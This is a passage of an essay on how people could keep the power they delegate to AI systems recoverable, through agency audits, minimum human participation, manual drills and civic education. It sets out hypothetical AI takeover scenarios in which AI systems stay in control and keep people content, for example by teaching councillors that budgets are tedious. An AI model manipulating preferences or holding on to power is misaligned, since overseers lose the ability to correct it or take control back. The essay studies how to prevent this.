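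A better voting rule can't entirely solve this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if a rule puts three or more options in a consistent order, respects every unanimous preference, and compares any two options without regard to the others, one voter must be a dictator. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) explains that the main reason for the last condition is to prevent agenda manipulation. Full protection of this kind would therefore give power to one person.

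In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That structure alone doesn't make the arrangement permanent, since an absolute monarch is also such a coalition and many monarchs have fallen. Boudreaux's reasons for expecting permanence are empirical claims: that AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, that people might no longer have the skills to take it, and that removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

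Social choice theory also takes preferences as given. If an assistant had taught five human councillors that budgets are tedious, every coalition would still be made up of humans and the measures would show no loss. They also would not show that officials had stopped carrying out the council's decisions. The measures can track who has authority, but under managed contentment people may keep all their authority and not want to use it.

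### Ways back that need little motive

People who no longer want power might get another chance to take it back if whoever provides for them failed. In December 2001 Argentina's government, unable to pay its debts, restricted bank withdrawals. Crowds, many of them middle class, banged saucepans in the streets, and the president resigned within three weeks. Neighbours set up assemblies across Buenos Aires that ran kitchens and bought food together, and workers took over more than a hundred failing businesses. But most of the assemblies disappeared within two years as the economy recovered, and a candidate from an established party won the presidency in 2003.

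Argentina's crisis gave people a motive almost overnight, but many mainly wanted their savings and jobs back. A contented population whose supplies stopped would probably follow whoever restored them first. To hold power after such a crisis, people would have to keep organising once supplies returned, and some would have to know enough to run the system or supervise the people running it.

A dissenting minority can keep an alternative alive for everyone else. After American women won the vote in 1920, the National Woman's Party campaigned for an equal rights amendment to the Constitution for four decades, with few members and little public interest. The sociologist Verta Taylor argued in 1989 that such groups sustain a movement through periods when it can't attract support. When large numbers of women organised again in the 1960s, they could take up an existing demand and work with experienced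 campaigners. Congress passed the amendment in 1972, though too few states ratified it in time.

This route requires the minority to keep training successors for as long as the contentment lasts, and the ruler to tolerate or overlook the training. The majority must also be willing to listen to the minority when the time comes. A community such as the Amish might preserve useful skills, but people who want to be left alone may not want to help govern everyone else.

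A ruler might also offer people a real choice. The king of Bhutan, who had made happiness an official aim of government, gave up much of his power from 1998 onwards, although many of his subjects asked him to keep it. Nearly 80% of registered voters took part in the first election for the National Assembly in 2008, and in 2013 they voted the governing party out. They learned to use power they had not demanded. They had practised in local councils, which the king had been setting up since 1981. Bhutan is not a pure case of contentment, because around 1990 about 100,000 ethnic Nepalis fled or were forced out.

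Voters in Liechtenstein, who are among the richest in the world, have chosen to give their prince more power and to let him keep it. In 2003 he asked for more power and said he would move to Vienna if they refused, and 64% agreed. In 2012, 76% voted against limiting his veto. A single vote, especially one held under a threat, may mostly measure how used people are to the present arrangement. A fairer process would offer the choice more than once and let people govern something small before they decided about everything.

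### Keeping recovery possible

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people can still reverse delegation to machines as long as they keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. To protect these conditions, Moon and Boudreaux recommend evaluating how AI affects human decision-making, requiring minimum human participation in high-stakes matters such as democratic government and military force, recording who belongs to decisive coalitions over time, and testing whether organisations could return to human control.

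Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are still developing these evaluations, which they call agency audits. An audit could record how often people override an AI system, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. A low override rate could mean that people aren't checking the system's advice or that the advice is good. An auditor could find out which by planting some bad recommendations. If officials approve 95 of 100 ordinary recommendations but reject nine of ten planted errors, they are checking the system's work.

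Participation thresholds are easier to write into law. On the mixed council, a rule that every decision needs at least two human votes would disqualify the three coalitions made up of one human and both AI systems, but it wouldn't make the humans think. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) questions the assumption that human review preserves accountability. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, in cases that relied on faulty accounting software called Horizon. Lawyers and judges took part in every case. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a Washington Stand commentary urging Congress to protect human authority by law, makes a similar point about forms that still carry a human signature. A legal threshold gives someone the right to refuse, which is worth having, but that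 person also needs the time and knowledge to use it.

Practising without the machines does more to preserve ability. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. Chin and colleagues describe a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and a good drill would exercise all of it. Engineers who can close a switch also need instruments they can read without the AI system, and somebody with the authority to give the order. Chin and colleagues also think control requires being able to reset goals, so citizens would need practice in changing a system's purpose as well as running it.

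The most direct test of reversibility is to switch a system off for a week each year and have people run the service. If output fell by 30% that week, the year's output would fall by about 0.6%. The test would also expose errors in the manual while someone still knew how to correct them. But the loss would grow with dependence, so the countries that most needed the test would have the strongest reasons to cancel it. Contented citizens would probably see it as a pointless nuisance. A law could make the system's authority expire unless people renewed it after a successful test, so that neglect would no longer keep the machines in power. This works only while the ruler can't change the law.

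These measures could matter even if they never made recovery likely in any particular year. If they kept the yearly chance of recovery at 0.25% or higher, the arrangement would have at most about an 8% chance of surviving another thousand years.

### The objection that this is also preference shaping

Safeguards only work if people care enough to attend drills, so somebody would have to teach children to care. A critic could object that teaching children to want power shapes their preferences as surely as teaching them to be satisfied without it. Governments have often described indoctrination as civic education, so the objection deserves an answer.

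One answer to the critic is that teachers can tell pupils what they hope to achieve and why, and let them hear the case for leaving government to machines. A ruler who wanted docile subjects could hardly be so open about his lessons. But six-year-olds can't weigh such reasons, so openness doesn't settle how to bring up young children. The fact that no upbringing is neutral weakens the critic's complaint, but it doesn't show which upbringing is better.

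A stronger answer is to teach pupils how to govern and let them decide whether they want to. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Discussing that case in 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults shouldn't close off important choices before children are old enough to make them. Someone who has learned to read a budget and chair a meeting can still decide that politics is dull and stay out of it, but someone who never learned can't easily start on the day the machines fail.

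Critics reply that nobody can keep every future open, because time spent on budgets can't be spent on the violin. But people may need only a few hours, and the choice those hours protect affects everybody. The harder problem is that people tend to lose abilities they never use, so lessons in childhood wouldn't be enough. Adults could keep their skills through something like jury service, which requires people to exercise judgement for a few days whether or not they enjoy it. A town could choose its budget committee the way courts choose jurors.
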